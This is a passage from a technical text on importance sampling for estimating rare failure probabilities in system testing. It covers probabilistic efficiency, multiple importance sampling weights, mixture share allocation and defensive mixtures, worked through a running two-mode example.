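Moving the left boundary from −3.5 to −5 reduces the left mode's probability to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.02% of μ. With the proposal still centred at 3, the left mode adds 184 to the second moment, and the variance is about 137,000 times that of plain Monte Carlo, so the proposal is still terrible by the usual standard. However, 10,000 runs will almost certainly give an estimate close to 0.00135 with a standard error of 0.000025, and the missing probability is only about a hundredth of that standard error. The omission would be as large as the standard error after about 75 million runs, compared with 114 runs when the boundary is at −3.5.

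Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue from cases like this that variance is too strict a test of a proposal. Variance matters because, by Chebyshev's inequality, a small variance guarantees that the estimate is probably close to μ. But an estimate can have a huge variance and still be close to μ nearly every time.

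Bai and colleagues therefore define efficiency by how close the estimate is likely to be to the true probability. For a tolerance ε, such as 5%, they take the smallest δ such that the estimate's relative error exceeds δ with probability at most ε. A proposal is strongly probabilistically efficient if δ goes to zero as the failure probability μ shrinks, with a number of runs that grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if δ merely stays below 1.

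Their main argument splits the failure region into a part that the proposal handles well, with probability μ₁, and a remainder with probability μ₂. Let σ₁² be the variance per run from the first part alone, and let r be the chance that one draw lands in the remainder. In n runs, the chance of any draw landing there is at most nr. If none does, the remainder contributes nothing to the estimate, and the error from leaving it out is exactly μ₂. Chebyshev's inequality covers the first part, and together these give

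δ ≤ √(σ₁² / (n μ₁² (ε − nr))) + μ₂/μ.

With the boundary at −5, 10,000 runs and ε = 5%, the error bound is 8.3%. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the full variance instead would give a bound of 450 times μ. With the boundary at −3.5, the error bound is 23%, of which 15 percentage points come from the missing mode.

Bai and colleagues use this bound to prove that, under standard large deviations assumptions, a tilted proposal aimed at the single most likely failure point is strongly probabilistically efficient. If several points tie for most likely, the proposal must include all of them. The proof relies on the less likely modes' share of the failure probability shrinking as failure becomes rarer. When the boundaries of the running example move out to 6 and −7, the left mode's share falls from 14.7% to 0.13%, even though the variance explodes. But a tester has one system with a fixed failure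 probability, at which the less likely modes' share may still be large.

Their experiments support the theory to different degrees. In Glasserman and Wang's example, estimates from 10,000 samples were very similar whether or not the proposal covered the lower side. That side accounted for 0.8% of the probability with ten terms. With a hundred terms it accounted for practically none, and none of ten million draws landed there.

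Another experiment estimated how often a small neural network would misclassify an image of a handwritten digit perturbed with random noise. A week of computing found 100 dominating points, with more still to find, yet proposals that used between one and 41 of them gave nearly the same answer. This is weaker evidence that testers can ignore modes, because the one-point proposal could still reach the failures of dominating points it left out. Failures not covered by Lam's condition for the first point made up about 20% of the probability, but nearly 1% of the draws from that proposal landed among them.

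Bai and colleagues give an example in which the missed mode is large. Their ten-step random walk fails if it ever goes too far up or too far down, and the two failures are equally likely. A proposal aimed only at the upward failures gave estimates between 47% and 52% of those from a proposal that covered both directions. In the rarest case, it also had the narrower 95% interval, at plus or minus 7% compared with 12%. They count this as weak probabilistic efficiency because the order of magnitude is right. For a safety test, however, an estimate of half the true failure probability with a narrow error bar is dangerous, and the weak definition would also allow an estimate of a tenth of the true value.

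Choi and Glynn point out that the choice between proposals also depends on the number of runs. With the boundary at −3.5, the proposal centred at 3 usually gives a closer estimate than plain Monte Carlo up to about 29,000 runs, and a worse one after that. With the boundary at −5, the change happens at about 16 billion runs.

Bai and colleagues offer their criterion as a complement to variance for problems with too many dominating points to find, and say that covering all the points is safer where possible. To rely on the criterion, a tester has to know that the missing share μ₂/μ is small. The tester cannot learn this from runs drawn from the right-hand mode alone, and so has to draw some disturbances from the left-hand mode as well.

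## Weighting samples from several proposals

Suppose the tester in the running example now suspects both failure modes and splits the 10,000 runs evenly between two normal proposals for the disturbance, one centred at 3 and the other at −3.5, both with standard deviation 1. About half of the runs from each proposal fail, giving about 5,000 failures across both modes. There are several unbiased ways to combine these failures into one estimate, and their errors differ greatly.

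Computer graphics researchers faced the same choice in the 1990s. To compute the brightness of a lamp's reflection in a glossy surface, a program can pick random points on the lamp or random directions in which the surface reflects light. Picking points works well for small lamps and dull surfaces, and picking directions for large lamps and polished surfaces. Veach and Guibas (1995), in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, combined samples from several such methods, and Veach (1997), in *Multiple Importance Sampling*, set out the theory at length. The theory applies to any integral, including a failure probability.

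### The general estimator

Let there be J proposals q₁, …, q_J, with nⱼ draws from proposal j and n draws in total, and let xⱼᵢ be the i-th draw from proposal j. For each proposal the tester also chooses a weighting function λⱼ(x), which is the share of the failures at x that proposal j has to account for. The multiple importance sampling (MIS) estimate is

μ̂ = Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ λⱼ(xⱼᵢ) I(xⱼᵢ) p(xⱼᵢ)/qⱼ(xⱼᵢ).

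The multiple importance sampling estimator is unbiased if the weighting functions λⱼ(x) sum to one at every failure point x with positive nominal density and each λⱼ(x) is zero wherever the proposal density qⱼ(x) is zero.

To prove this, take a single draw from proposal j. The expected value of its term is

∫ λⱼ(x) I(x) [p(x)/qⱼ(x)] qⱼ(x) dx = ∫_F λⱼ(x) p(x) dx,

and the average of nⱼ such terms has the same expected value. Adding up the proposals gives

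Σⱼ ∫_F λⱼ(x) p(x) dx = ∫_F [Σⱼ λⱼ(x)] p(x) dx = ∫_F p(x) dx = μ.

The coverage condition now applies to the proposals together, so at least one proposal must be able to sample each failure, but none has to cover them all. A tester can therefore use proposals that each specialise in one mode. How well this works depends on the weighting functions. Veach shows that almost any unbiased way of combining independent samples corresponds to some choice of these functions.

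### Own-proposal weights

The simplest choice is to treat the two sets of runs as separate tests and average the results. Each failure then has an own-proposal weight, p(x)/qⱼ(x), where qⱼ is the density of the proposal that produced it. This is the general estimator with λⱼ(x) = nⱼ/n for all x, or one half for each of two equal sets.

| | Runs centred at 3 | Runs centred at −3.5 | Average of the two |
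|---|---|---|---|
| Typical estimate | 0.00135 | 0.00023 | 0.00079 |
| Expected value | 0.00158 | 0.00158 | 0.00158 |
| Second moment of one run | 2,500 | 144,500 | |

The typical result is 0.00079, half the true failure probability. Each set of runs is used to estimate all of μ but finds only one mode. The tester wants the sum of the two typical estimates, but averaging them gives half of it. Using all 10,000 runs on the right mode would have given an estimate only 15% too low, so adding the second proposal made the estimate worse.

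The estimator is still unbiased, for the same reason as with a single proposal. Very rarely, a draw lands in the mode that its own proposal misses and produces an enormous estimate. These rare estimates supply the missing half of the expected value. They also make the true standard error 2.7, or about 1,700 times μ, whereas the standard error that the tester calculates from a typical sample is 0.000018. The true failure probability is 44 of these calculated standard errors above the estimate.

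The shortfall grows with the number of proposals. If ten equally sampled proposals each cover one of ten well-separated modes, own-proposal weights typically give an estimate of a tenth of μ.

Giving more weight to the estimate that appears more precise can make the average far too low. Llorente and Martino show that the best constant weights are inversely proportional to the variances of the separate estimates. But the tester has only the sample variances, which are far too small when a proposal misses a mode. In the running example, the left-hand runs have the smaller sample variance, so they receive 97% of the weight, and the combined estimate drops to about 0.00027, or 17% of μ.

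### Deterministic-mixture weights

Constant weighting functions ignore where a failure lies. A failure near 3 is very likely to come from the proposal centred at 3, so that proposal should account for nearly all of such failures. One way to arrange this is to make each share proportional to the number of draws that the proposal is expected to place near x:

λⱼ(x) = nⱼqⱼ(x) / Σₖ nₖqₖ(x).

These functions sum to one, and each is zero where its proposal is zero. When we substitute them into the general estimator, nⱼ and qⱼ(x) cancel, which leaves

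μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(x) p(x)/ψ(x), where ψ(x) = Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) qⱼ(x),

and the sum runs over all n draws. The weight p(x)/ψ(x) divides by the average density of all the proposals, in proportion to their sample counts. This is the deterministic-mixture weight. Veach and Guibas called the method the balance heuristic, because a failure at x counts equally whichever proposal produced it.

In the running example, ψ is the average of the two normal densities. A draw from the proposal centred at 3 that lands just below −3.5 has an own-proposal weight of 3.27 million, but its deterministic-mixture weight is 0.0044 because the other proposal often produces disturbances there. No failure has a deterministic-mixture weight above 0.022.

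The estimate is now close to 0.00158 in nearly every test, with a relative standard error of about 2.3%. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 510 runs, compared with 63,000 for plain Monte Carlo and 1,150 for the single normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the failure distribution. Adding irrelevant disturbances does not change the number of runs needed if both proposals leave them at their nominal distribution, because their densities cancel in the weight.

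A tester who knew that failures above zero belonged to one mode and failures below zero to the other could get the same precision without a mixture. The tester would count only failures above zero in the right-hand runs and only failures below zero in the left-hand runs, then add the results. This is another valid choice of weighting functions, each equal to one on its own side and zero on the other. In a system with 20 disturbances, the boundary between the modes is much harder to find, and deterministic-mixture weights make the division automatically.

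Veach and Guibas also proposed sharper versions of the balance heuristic. The power heuristic raises each nⱼqⱼ(x) to a power, usually 2, before rescaling the shares to sum to one. The cutoff heuristic sets a proposal's share to zero if nⱼqⱼ(x) is less than a chosen fraction of the largest one. Both help when one proposal fits the integrand almost perfectly, because the other proposals then add some noise under the balance heuristic. They make practically no difference in the running example, where one proposal is more than a billion times denser than the other at every failure.

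### Fixed sample counts and random choice

The tester could also treat ψ as a single mixture proposal. Before each run, a coin toss would decide whether the disturbance comes from the normal distribution centred at 3 or the one centred at −3.5. The weights would be the same, but the number of runs from each component would vary from test to test, which would raise the relative standard error from about 2.3% to 2.4%.

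To see why, write αⱼ = nⱼ/n. Let mⱼ and vⱼ be the mean and variance of I(x)p(x)/ψ(x) when x comes from proposal j. The means average to μ, that is, Σⱼ αⱼmⱼ = μ. If the component is random, the variance of one run has a part from within the components and a part from the differences between their means:

Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ αⱼ(mⱼ − μ)².

With fixed counts, exactly nⱼ draws come from proposal j, so the variance of the estimate is

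(1/n²) Σⱼ nⱼvⱼ = (1/n) Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ.

Fixing the counts removes the part of the variance that depends on the differences between means. That part is never negative, so fixed counts are always at least as good as random ones.

In the running example, a run centred at 3 contributes 0.00270 on average and a run centred at −3.5 contributes 0.00047. If a coin toss picks the component for each run, each component gets 5,000 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A test with 50 extra runs from the component at 3 overestimates μ by about 0.7% on average. Fixing the counts at 5,000 each removes this error and cuts the variance by 9%.

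Fixed counts do not reduce the variance if the means are equal. The means are equal with mirror-image proposals for the two sides of a symmetric pendulum, and also with own-proposal weights, because every draw has expected value μ whichever proposal it comes from. Fixed counts require nothing extra from the tester. *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling* describes them as a form of Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard way of reducing variance by replacing a random quantity with its average.

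 The paper, from 2019, calls the version with coin tosses the random mixture estimator and the version with fixed counts the deterministic mixture estimator.

### How much better another weighting could be

The balance heuristic is not always the best choice of weighting functions, but Veach and Guibas proved a limit on how far it can fall short. Compare it with any other weighting functions that satisfy the two conditions and are never negative. Then

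Var(balance) ≤ Var(other) + (1/min nⱼ − 1/n) μ²,

where min nⱼ is the smallest of the sample counts. With two equal sets of runs, the extra term is μ²/n. In the running example, this means that no other non-negative weighting could bring the relative standard error below about 2.0%, compared with the 2.3% that the balance heuristic achieves.

The proof starts from the variance of the general estimator. Let cⱼ = ∫_F λⱼ(x)p(x) dx be the part of μ that proposal j accounts for. One term from proposal j has variance ∫_F λⱼ²p²/qⱼ dx − cⱼ², and averaging nⱼ independent terms divides this by nⱼ. The total is

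Var(μ̂) = ∫_F p(x)² Σⱼ λⱼ(x)²/(nⱼqⱼ(x)) dx − Σⱼ cⱼ²/nⱼ.

Call the integral T and the sum that we subtract from it S. The balance heuristic makes T as small as possible. At each failure x the weighting functions sum to one, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² ≤ [Σⱼ λⱼ²/(nⱼqⱼ)] · [Σⱼ nⱼqⱼ],

with equality only when λⱼ is proportional to nⱼqⱼ, which is the balance heuristic.

Another weighting can therefore win only by having a larger S, and S cannot vary much. The parts cⱼ sum to μ, so the same inequality gives S ≥ μ²/n. In the other direction,

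S ≤ (1/min nⱼ) Σⱼ cⱼ² ≤ (1/min nⱼ) (Σⱼ cⱼ)² = μ²/min nⱼ.

The middle step holds because the sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum. The values of S for any two weightings therefore differ by at most (1/min nⱼ − 1/n)μ², which completes the proof.

The guarantee weakens as the number of proposals grows. With J equal sets of runs, the extra term is (J − 1)μ²/n. For 100 proposals and 10,000 runs, this term alone corresponds to a relative standard error of 10%. The power and cutoff heuristics have similar guarantees, but their bounds multiply the other weighting's variance by a constant. Veach puts this constant at (1 + √J)/2 for the power heuristic with exponent 2, or about 1.21 for two proposals.

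If each run draws its component at random, S is replaced by μ²/n, which is the same for every weighting. The choice of weighting then affects only T, and no weighting does better than the balance heuristic.

### Negative weights

The bound holds only if the weighting functions are never negative. Veach and Guibas assumed this without stating it, as Kondapaneni, Vévoda and colleagues pointed out in *Optimal Multiple Importance Sampling* (2019). If some cⱼ are negative, the sum of their squares can exceed the square of their sum, and the upper limit on S fails. Negative weights do not cause bias, because the proof of unbiasedness does not depend on the sign of λⱼ.

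For example, suppose the disturbance is uniform between 0 and 1 and the system fails below 0.5, so that μ = 0.5. The tester makes one draw from the nominal distribution q₁ and one from q₂, which is uniform between 0.5 and 1 and never produces a failure. With non-negative weights, the draw from q₂ adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate is 1 if the draw from q₁ produces a failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.25. By the bound, no non-negative weighting can have a variance below 0.125.

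But I(x)p(x) equals q₁(x) − 0.5q₂(x) at every x, so the tester can count every draw from q₁ as 1 and every draw from q₂ as −0.5, whether or not it fails. The estimate is then always 0.5, so its variance is zero.

The best weighting functions in general use the same idea. The tester chooses coefficients a₁, …, a_J so that the sum Σⱼ aⱼqⱼ(x) is as close as possible to I(x)p(x). The integral of this sum is exactly Σⱼ aⱼ, because each proposal integrates to one. Only the difference still needs an estimate, and the balance heuristic supplies it:

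μ̂ = Σⱼ aⱼ + (1/n) Σ [I(x)p(x) − Σⱼ aⱼqⱼ(x)]/ψ(x).

Statisticians call the subtracted function a control variate. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed coefficients, and setting them all to zero gives back the balance heuristic. The best coefficients solve J linear equations, one for each j:

Σₖ aₖ ∫ qⱼ(x)qₖ(x)/ψ(x) dx = ∫ I(x)p(x)qⱼ(x)/ψ(x) dx.

Kondapaneni and colleagues proved that no other weighting functions, positive or negative, give a lower variance for the same proposals and sample counts. They note that Owen and Zhou had proposed an estimator of the same form in 2000, starting from control variates.

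In one of their test problems, with three proposals and one draw from each, the balance heuristic has a variance of 1.33. The 1995 bound would put the minimum at about 0.8, but the optimal weights reach 0.31. In another problem, where one proposal fits the integrand closely, the balance heuristic has a variance of 0.158. Using only the draw from that proposal gives 0.044, and the optimal weights give 0.018.

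The tester has to estimate the integrals in the equations from the runs. Using coefficients fitted to earlier batches of runs keeps the estimate unbiased. Fitting them to the same runs introduces a bias roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs. However, this version was more accurate in three of the four rendered scenes that Kondapaneni and colleagues tested. Safe runs now contribute to the estimate too, so the tester cannot discard them. An unlucky sample can give a negative estimate of the failure probability.

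In the running example, the best coefficients are close to 0.00135 and 0.00023, the probabilities of the two modes, but they reduce the variance by less than 0.1%, which isn't worth the effort. The two proposals hardly overlap, so the subtracted function divided by ψ is almost constant across the draws from each one, and subtracting a constant removes no variance. The gains come when proposals overlap, as they do when a tester adds a broad defensive component to a well-fitted proposal. Even then, a sum of a few smooth densities cannot exactly match I(x)p(x), which drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the failure region.

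### Six ways to sample and weight

Several weights besides the own-proposal and deterministic-mixture weights divide the nominal density by some combination of proposals. Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling*, classified the possibilities for N equally important proposals and N draws. They considered three ways to choose the proposals and five denominators for the weights. Many of the 15 combinations coincide, which leaves six distinct schemes. In the schemes labelled R, each draw picks a proposal at random, so some proposals may repeat, and about 37% go unused when there are many proposals. In the schemes labelled N, each proposal produces exactly one draw.

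Elvira and colleagues compared the schemes on a density with two equal normal peaks at −3 and 3, using two proposals that match the peaks exactly. They estimated the total probability, which is 1, and the mean, which is 0, from two draws.

| Scheme | Denominator of the weight | Variance of the total | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The proposal that produced the draw | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
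| R2 | Average of the proposals actually picked | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| R3 | Average of all proposals | 0 | 5 |
| N1 | The proposal that produced the draw | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| N2 | Average of the proposals not yet used | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| N3 | Average of all proposals | 0 | 0.5 |

N1 is the own-proposal scheme from the running example. N3 uses deterministic-mixture weights and draws a fixed number of samples from each component, while R3 uses the same weights but chooses the component at random for each sample. Fixing the counts matters much more here than in the running example because the two components have very different means, −3 and 3.

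R2 has half the variance of R1 because half of the time it picks both proposals and uses the full mixture as the denominator. The rest of the time, it picks the same proposal twice, and the denominator contains only that proposal. Similarly, N2 uses the full mixture for one draw and a single proposal for the other.

For any number of proposals, Elvira and colleagues proved that

Var(R1) = Var(N1) ≥ Var(R3) ≥ Var(N3),

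provided that the variances are finite. For two proposals they also proved that R2 and N2 have equal variances, between those of N1 and N3. They expect R2 and N2 to stay between N1 and N3 with more proposals but did not prove it. LLorente and Martino go further and call N3 optimal among all valid sampling and weighting strategies. That is too strong, since the weights that Kondapaneni and colleagues derived can do better. Among the schemes with a proof, though, N3 is the best, and Elvira and Martino advise against N1 wherever possible, although many published algorithms use it.

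### The cost of density evaluations

Deterministic-mixture weights require more computation than own-proposal weights because the tester has to evaluate all J proposal densities at every failure. Safe runs need no weight unless the tester uses a control variate. The tester must also be able to compute every proposal's density at any point, which rules out search algorithms that produce failures without a known density.

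The extra work is trivial with two proposals. With one draw from each of N proposals, N3 can need N² density evaluations, whereas N1 needs N. For 10,000 proposals, that is up to 100 million evaluations. At a microsecond each, they would take 100 seconds, about as long as two of the truck simulations that Warner and colleagues ran. The 10,000 simulations would take more than five days. In Veach's rendering tests, the extra densities and weighting functions took less than 5% of the running time. The extra computation matters more when the simulator is fast, or when a method keeps adding new proposals to the mixture during testing.

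A partial mixture requires fewer density evaluations. The tester splits the proposals into groups before the test and divides each failure's nominal density by the average density of the proposals in its own group. With P equal groups, the number of evaluations falls from N² to N²/P. One group gives N3, and N groups of one proposal each give N1. *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (2015) proves that the variance of a partial mixture lies between those of N3 and N1, and that merging any two groups never increases it.

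The choice of groups can matter more than their number, because each group has to estimate the whole of μ. Suppose the running example has four proposals with 2,500 runs each, two centred at 3 and two centred at −3.5. If similar proposals are grouped together, the group with both proposals at 3 finds only the right-hand mode, and the typical estimate is again half of the true value. If each group has one proposal at 3 and one at −3.5, the weights are exactly those of the full mixture. The relative standard error is then 2.3%, with half as many density evaluations as the full mixture needs.

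A tester who does not know which proposals cover which modes could assign them to groups at random. With 100 proposals, 50 for each of two modes, and ten groups of ten, the chance that at least one group lacks a mode is about 1%. The risk is higher if only a few proposals cover a mode. Elvira and Martino describe the best way to form groups as an open problem. One variant lets a proposal belong to several groups. Another forms the groups after seeing the samples, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

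## Choosing mixture weights and a defensive component

So far the tester in the running example has split the 10,000 runs evenly between the proposal centred at 3 and the one centred at −3.5. But the right mode is almost six times as probable as the left, so errors in its estimate matter more, and it should get more of the runs.

### The best share for each mode

Suppose that a system has K well-separated failure modes A₁, …, A_K. Each mode has its own component qₖ, which receives a share αₖ of the runs. Inside mode k the other components are negligible, so the mixture density ψ(x) is close to αₖqₖ(x). Let

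Mₖ = ∫ p(x)²/qₖ(x) dx over Aₖ

be the second moment that component k would have on its own mode if it received every run. If each run picks its component at random, the variance of one run is

Σₖ Mₖ/αₖ − μ².

The shares sum to one, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

(Σₖ √Mₖ)² ≤ (Σₖ Mₖ/αₖ)(Σₖ αₖ) = Σₖ Mₖ/αₖ,

with equality only when αₖ is proportional to √Mₖ. The best share for random choice is therefore proportional to the square root of the mode's second moment.

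With fixed sample counts, the variance is instead Σₖ (Mₖ − μₖ²)/αₖ, where μₖ is the probability of mode k. Each numerator is the variance of one run when component k estimates only its own mode. By the same argument, each component's best share is proportional to the corresponding standard deviation.

| | Right mode | Left mode |
|---|---|---|
| Second moment Mₖ | 7.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Standard deviation | 0.00248 | 0.00046 |
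| Best share, random choice | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Best share, fixed counts | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| Share of the failure probability | 85.3% | 14.7% |

Moving from equal shares to about 85% and 15% cuts the relative standard error from about 2.3% to 1.9%. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 350 runs instead of 510. Fixing the number of runs from each component no longer helps much, because the average contribution per run is now about the same for both, 0.0016 for the right component and 0.0015 for the left.

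The tester doesn't need to find these shares exactly. Any share between 70% and 93% for the right-hand component keeps the relative standard error below 2.0%. Giving the left-hand component too small a share is more harmful. The error is 3.3% when its share is 1%, and 9.4% when its share is 0.1%, which is ten runs.

Llorente and Martino give the standard-deviation rule for multiple importance sampling in general and trace it to survey sampling, where it is known as Cochran-Neyman allocation. The rule becomes circular when proposals overlap, because deterministic-mixture weights depend on the sample counts, and changing the counts changes the standard deviations used to choose them. This does not happen for well-separated modes, because each component accounts for all of its own mode regardless of the counts.

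The best shares for estimating the total failure probability can give a much less precise estimate for one mode than for the other. With 85% for the right mode and 15% for the left, the relative standard error is 2.0% for the right mode's probability and 5.0% for the left's. Equal shares give 2.6% and 2.8%. A tester who wants to know how often each kind of failure happens, perhaps because one kind is much more harmful, may therefore prefer equal shares.

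### Shares equal to the modes' probabilities

A simpler rule is to give each component its mode's share of the failure probability, μₖ/μ. This is what minimising the forward KL divergence does. Inside mode k, log q(x) is close to log αₖ + log qₖ(x), so the part of the divergence that depends on the shares is

−Σₖ (μₖ/μ) log αₖ,

which is smallest when αₖ = μₖ/μ.

To compare this rule with the best shares, let cₖ be the relative standard deviation of one run when component k estimates μₖ alone. Then Mₖ = μₖ²(1 + cₖ²), and the best shares are proportional to

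μₖ√(1 + cₖ²) for random choice, and μₖcₖ for fixed counts.

The probability rule leaves out the second factor, which measures how badly a component fits its mode. If all the components fit equally well, this factor cancels and the rules give the same shares. In the running example, c is 1.84 on the right and 1.99 on the left, so the probability rule is almost exactly as good as the best shares.

The rules differ when one component fits much worse than another. Suppose two modes are equally probable, with c = 0.5 for one component and c = 10 for the other. The probability rule splits the runs evenly and needs about 5,000 runs for a relative standard error of 10%. The best fixed counts give 95% of the runs to the poorly fitting component and need about 2,800 runs for the same error.

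Hesterberg (1995) used another rule in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. This rule makes each component's share proportional to the importance weight at the component's centre, p(mₖ)/qₖ(mₖ), which approximately minimises the largest weight that any failure can have. In the running example, it gives shares of 84% and 16% and lowers the largest weight from 0.022 to 0.013.

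Hesterberg developed the method to estimate how likely an electricity company was to run out of the oil it burned in winter when its other power stations could not meet demand. In a simplified version of the model, the probability was about 0.003, and a shortage could come from high net demand in December, January, February or any combination of the three. Hesterberg gave each of the seven combinations its own component, divided half of the runs among these components, and drew the other half from the nominal distribution. Of 500 runs, the component for December and January together received 117, and the one for February alone received one. This design reduced the variance of the estimated shortage probability by a factor of 55 relative to plain Monte Carlo, compared with a factor of 12 for a simpler design with the nominal distribution and a single tilted component.

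February's share came to only a quarter of a run, so Hesterberg rounded it up. After rounding, the tester has to recalculate the shares from the actual counts before computing weights, because the denominator of each weight must be the density of the mixture that was used.

### Finding the weights from a pilot sample

In practice the tester does not know the second moments, and the components may overlap. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, proved that choosing the weights is still a convex problem. At a given failure x, the contribution to the second moment is

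p(x)² / Σⱼ αⱼqⱼ(x).

The denominator is linear in the shares, and the reciprocal of a positive linear function is convex. The sum over all the failures is therefore convex too, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. This holds only while the components stay fixed, because optimising their centres and widths is not generally a convex problem.

The tester can estimate the second moment for any set of shares from a single pilot sample. If the pilot draws came from a mixture with shares α′, the estimate for shares α is

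(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)² / [q_α(xᵢ) q_α′(xᵢ)],

where q_α and q_α′ are the two mixture densities. This estimate is also convex in α, and minimising it requires no new simulations. The tester then draws a second sample with the improved shares.

He and Owen tested this on a system with three normal disturbances and eight failure regions, each 16 times less probable than the one before. The total failure probability was 6.67 × 10⁻⁵. To imitate a tester who knows roughly where the failures are but not how widely they spread, they placed twelve components of different widths at each of nine points. Adding the nominal distribution made 109 components, many of them useless. Equal shares reduced the variance by a factor of 65 compared with plain Monte Carlo. Shares based on a pilot of 10,000 runs reduced it by a factor of 1,664, about 25 times better. Two components at the most probable region together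 received 84% of the runs.

The whole procedure took 9.6 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for equal shares. The simulator in this test was a simple formula. With a truck simulation that takes 47 seconds per run, the extra time would be negligible.

The gain was large because many of the components were poor. With two well-placed components, as in the running example, the best shares reduce the variance by only about a third.

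A pilot sample can also mislead the optimiser. As in the cross-entropy method, a mode with no failures in the sample has no influence on the fit, so its component may get a share of zero. He and Owen therefore set a minimum share ε for each of the J components. They proved that, with the control variates described below, this multiplies the lowest possible variance by at most

(1 − ε)/(1 − Jε).

In the tests, every component received at least a tenth of an equal share, so Jε was 0.1 and the increase was at most 11%.

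Errors in the shares can matter more than they do in the running example. If the best share of every component is positive, the variance is flat near its minimum, so halving a small error cuts the extra variance it causes to about a quarter. But if the best share of some component is zero, the extra variance can grow in proportion to the share that component receives.

### A defensive component

All these rules divide runs among the modes that the tester already knows about. To limit the harm from the others, Hesterberg proposed a defensive mixture, in which the nominal distribution is one of the components. With a nominal share a and some other proposal q, the density is

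q_def(x) = a p(x) + (1 − a) q(x).

Since q_def(x) is never less than a p(x), every importance weight satisfies

p(x)/q_def(x) ≤ 1/a.

With 10% nominal sampling, no weight can exceed 10, however badly q fits. In a long simulation, x is the whole sequence of disturbances, so the bound holds only if the nominal component generates complete runs.

The second moment is the integral of p(x) times the weight over the failure region, so it is at most μ/a. The variance is therefore at most

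(1/n)(μ/a − μ²),

or roughly 1/a times that of plain Monte Carlo. This makes sense, because about an of the runs are plain Monte Carlo runs. Bounded weights also make it possible to calculate rigorous confidence limits.

The defensive component increases the error only slightly when q is already good. Adding 10% nominal sampling to the 85% and 15% mixture raises the relative standard error from 1.9% to 2.0%. Hesterberg found a similar increase when estimating a 1% tail probability of a normal distribution from 40 draws. A 10% nominal share raised the mean squared error from 0.068 to 0.075, in squared percentage points, and a 50% share raised it to 0.13. Plain Monte Carlo had a mean squared error of 2.475.

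Hesterberg generally used nominal shares between 10% and 50%, choosing larger shares for harder problems or when the same runs had to estimate several quantities. In the same test, the proposal without a defensive component estimated the mean of the distribution with an error of 16.4, and a 10% nominal share reduced this error to 0.096.

### Defence when a mode is missing

Return to the tester who knows only about the right mode and uses the single proposal centred at 3. Replacing 10% of the runs with nominal runs changes the result as follows:

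| 10,000 runs | Proposal at 3 only | With 10% nominal runs | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left mode's second moment | 2,500 | 0.0023 | 0.00023 |
| Chance of missing the left mode | 99.99996% | 79% | 10% |
| True relative standard error | 32,000% | 30% | 25% |

The left mode's second moment falls by a factor of about a million, because its failures now have a weight of 10 instead of several million. But the 1,000 nominal runs contain only 0.23 left-hand failures on average, so they miss the mode about 79% of the time. When they miss it, the tester gets an estimate of about 0.00135 with a reported relative standard error of 2.0%. This is almost the same wrong estimate as before, and the reported error again doesn't account for the missed mode.

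About 18% of the time, exactly one run fails on the left. Its weight of 10 adds 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.00235, which is 48% above the true value. The reported relative standard error also rises, to 43%. This result is less accurate but more useful, because no failure on the right has a weight above 0.0123, so the tester can see from a single weight of 10 where to add a component.

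The defended proposal is less precise than plain Monte Carlo here because it makes only a tenth as many nominal runs. In general, suppose q covers its own modes well but misses a share s of the failure probability. The missed modes contribute sμ/a to the second moment, compared with μ for all the modes under plain Monte Carlo. The defended proposal is therefore more precise only if its nominal share a exceeds s. In the running example, s is 14.7% and a is 10%.

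A defensive component works very well when the missed mode is small. With the left boundary at −5, the variance without defence was about 137,000 times that of plain Monte Carlo, but giving the nominal density a 10% share of the mixture brings the relative standard error down to 2.3%.

With a larger nominal share, the runs also find missing modes more often. With half of the runs nominal and the boundary back at −3.5, the chance of missing the left mode falls to 31% and the relative standard error to 14%. However, nominal runs find a mode no faster than plain Monte Carlo. To have a 95% chance of seeing a mode with probability μₖ, the tester needs about 3/(aμₖ) runs in total. With a 10% nominal share, this is 129,000 runs for the left mode and 30 million for a mode with a probability of one in a million. The defensive component limits the damage a missing mode can do, but it is not a practical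 way to discover rare modes. Owen notes that a mixture can cover all the modes "(that we know of)".

Optimising the weights does not solve this problem, because a pilot sample that missed a failure mode contains no evidence that guarding against that mode is useful. In He and Owen's rare-event test, the optimised weight on the nominal distribution was at most about 0.13%, close to the minimum they had set. They suggest that one might set a higher minimum for the defensive component than for the others.

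A broader defensive component can reach a missing mode more often. If the 10% share goes to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, about 120 of its 1,000 runs land in the left mode, and the relative standard error falls to 3%. But the bound on the weights rises from 10 to 30, and it grows with the number of disturbances. If the component widens 20 disturbances in the same way, the bound is 3²⁰/0.1, or about 35 billion. With the nominal distribution as the defensive component, the bound stays at 10 for any number of disturbances. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) uses a broad, heavy-tailed component and gradually reduces its share as the rest of the mixture improves.

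### Component densities as control variates

A defensive mixture is never much worse than plain Monte Carlo, but, as Owen points out, it may not be nearly as good as q alone. If q is the exact failure distribution, using it alone gives zero error. If each run instead has a 10% chance of being drawn from the nominal distribution, the relative standard error becomes 0.33/√n, because the number of runs from q is random.

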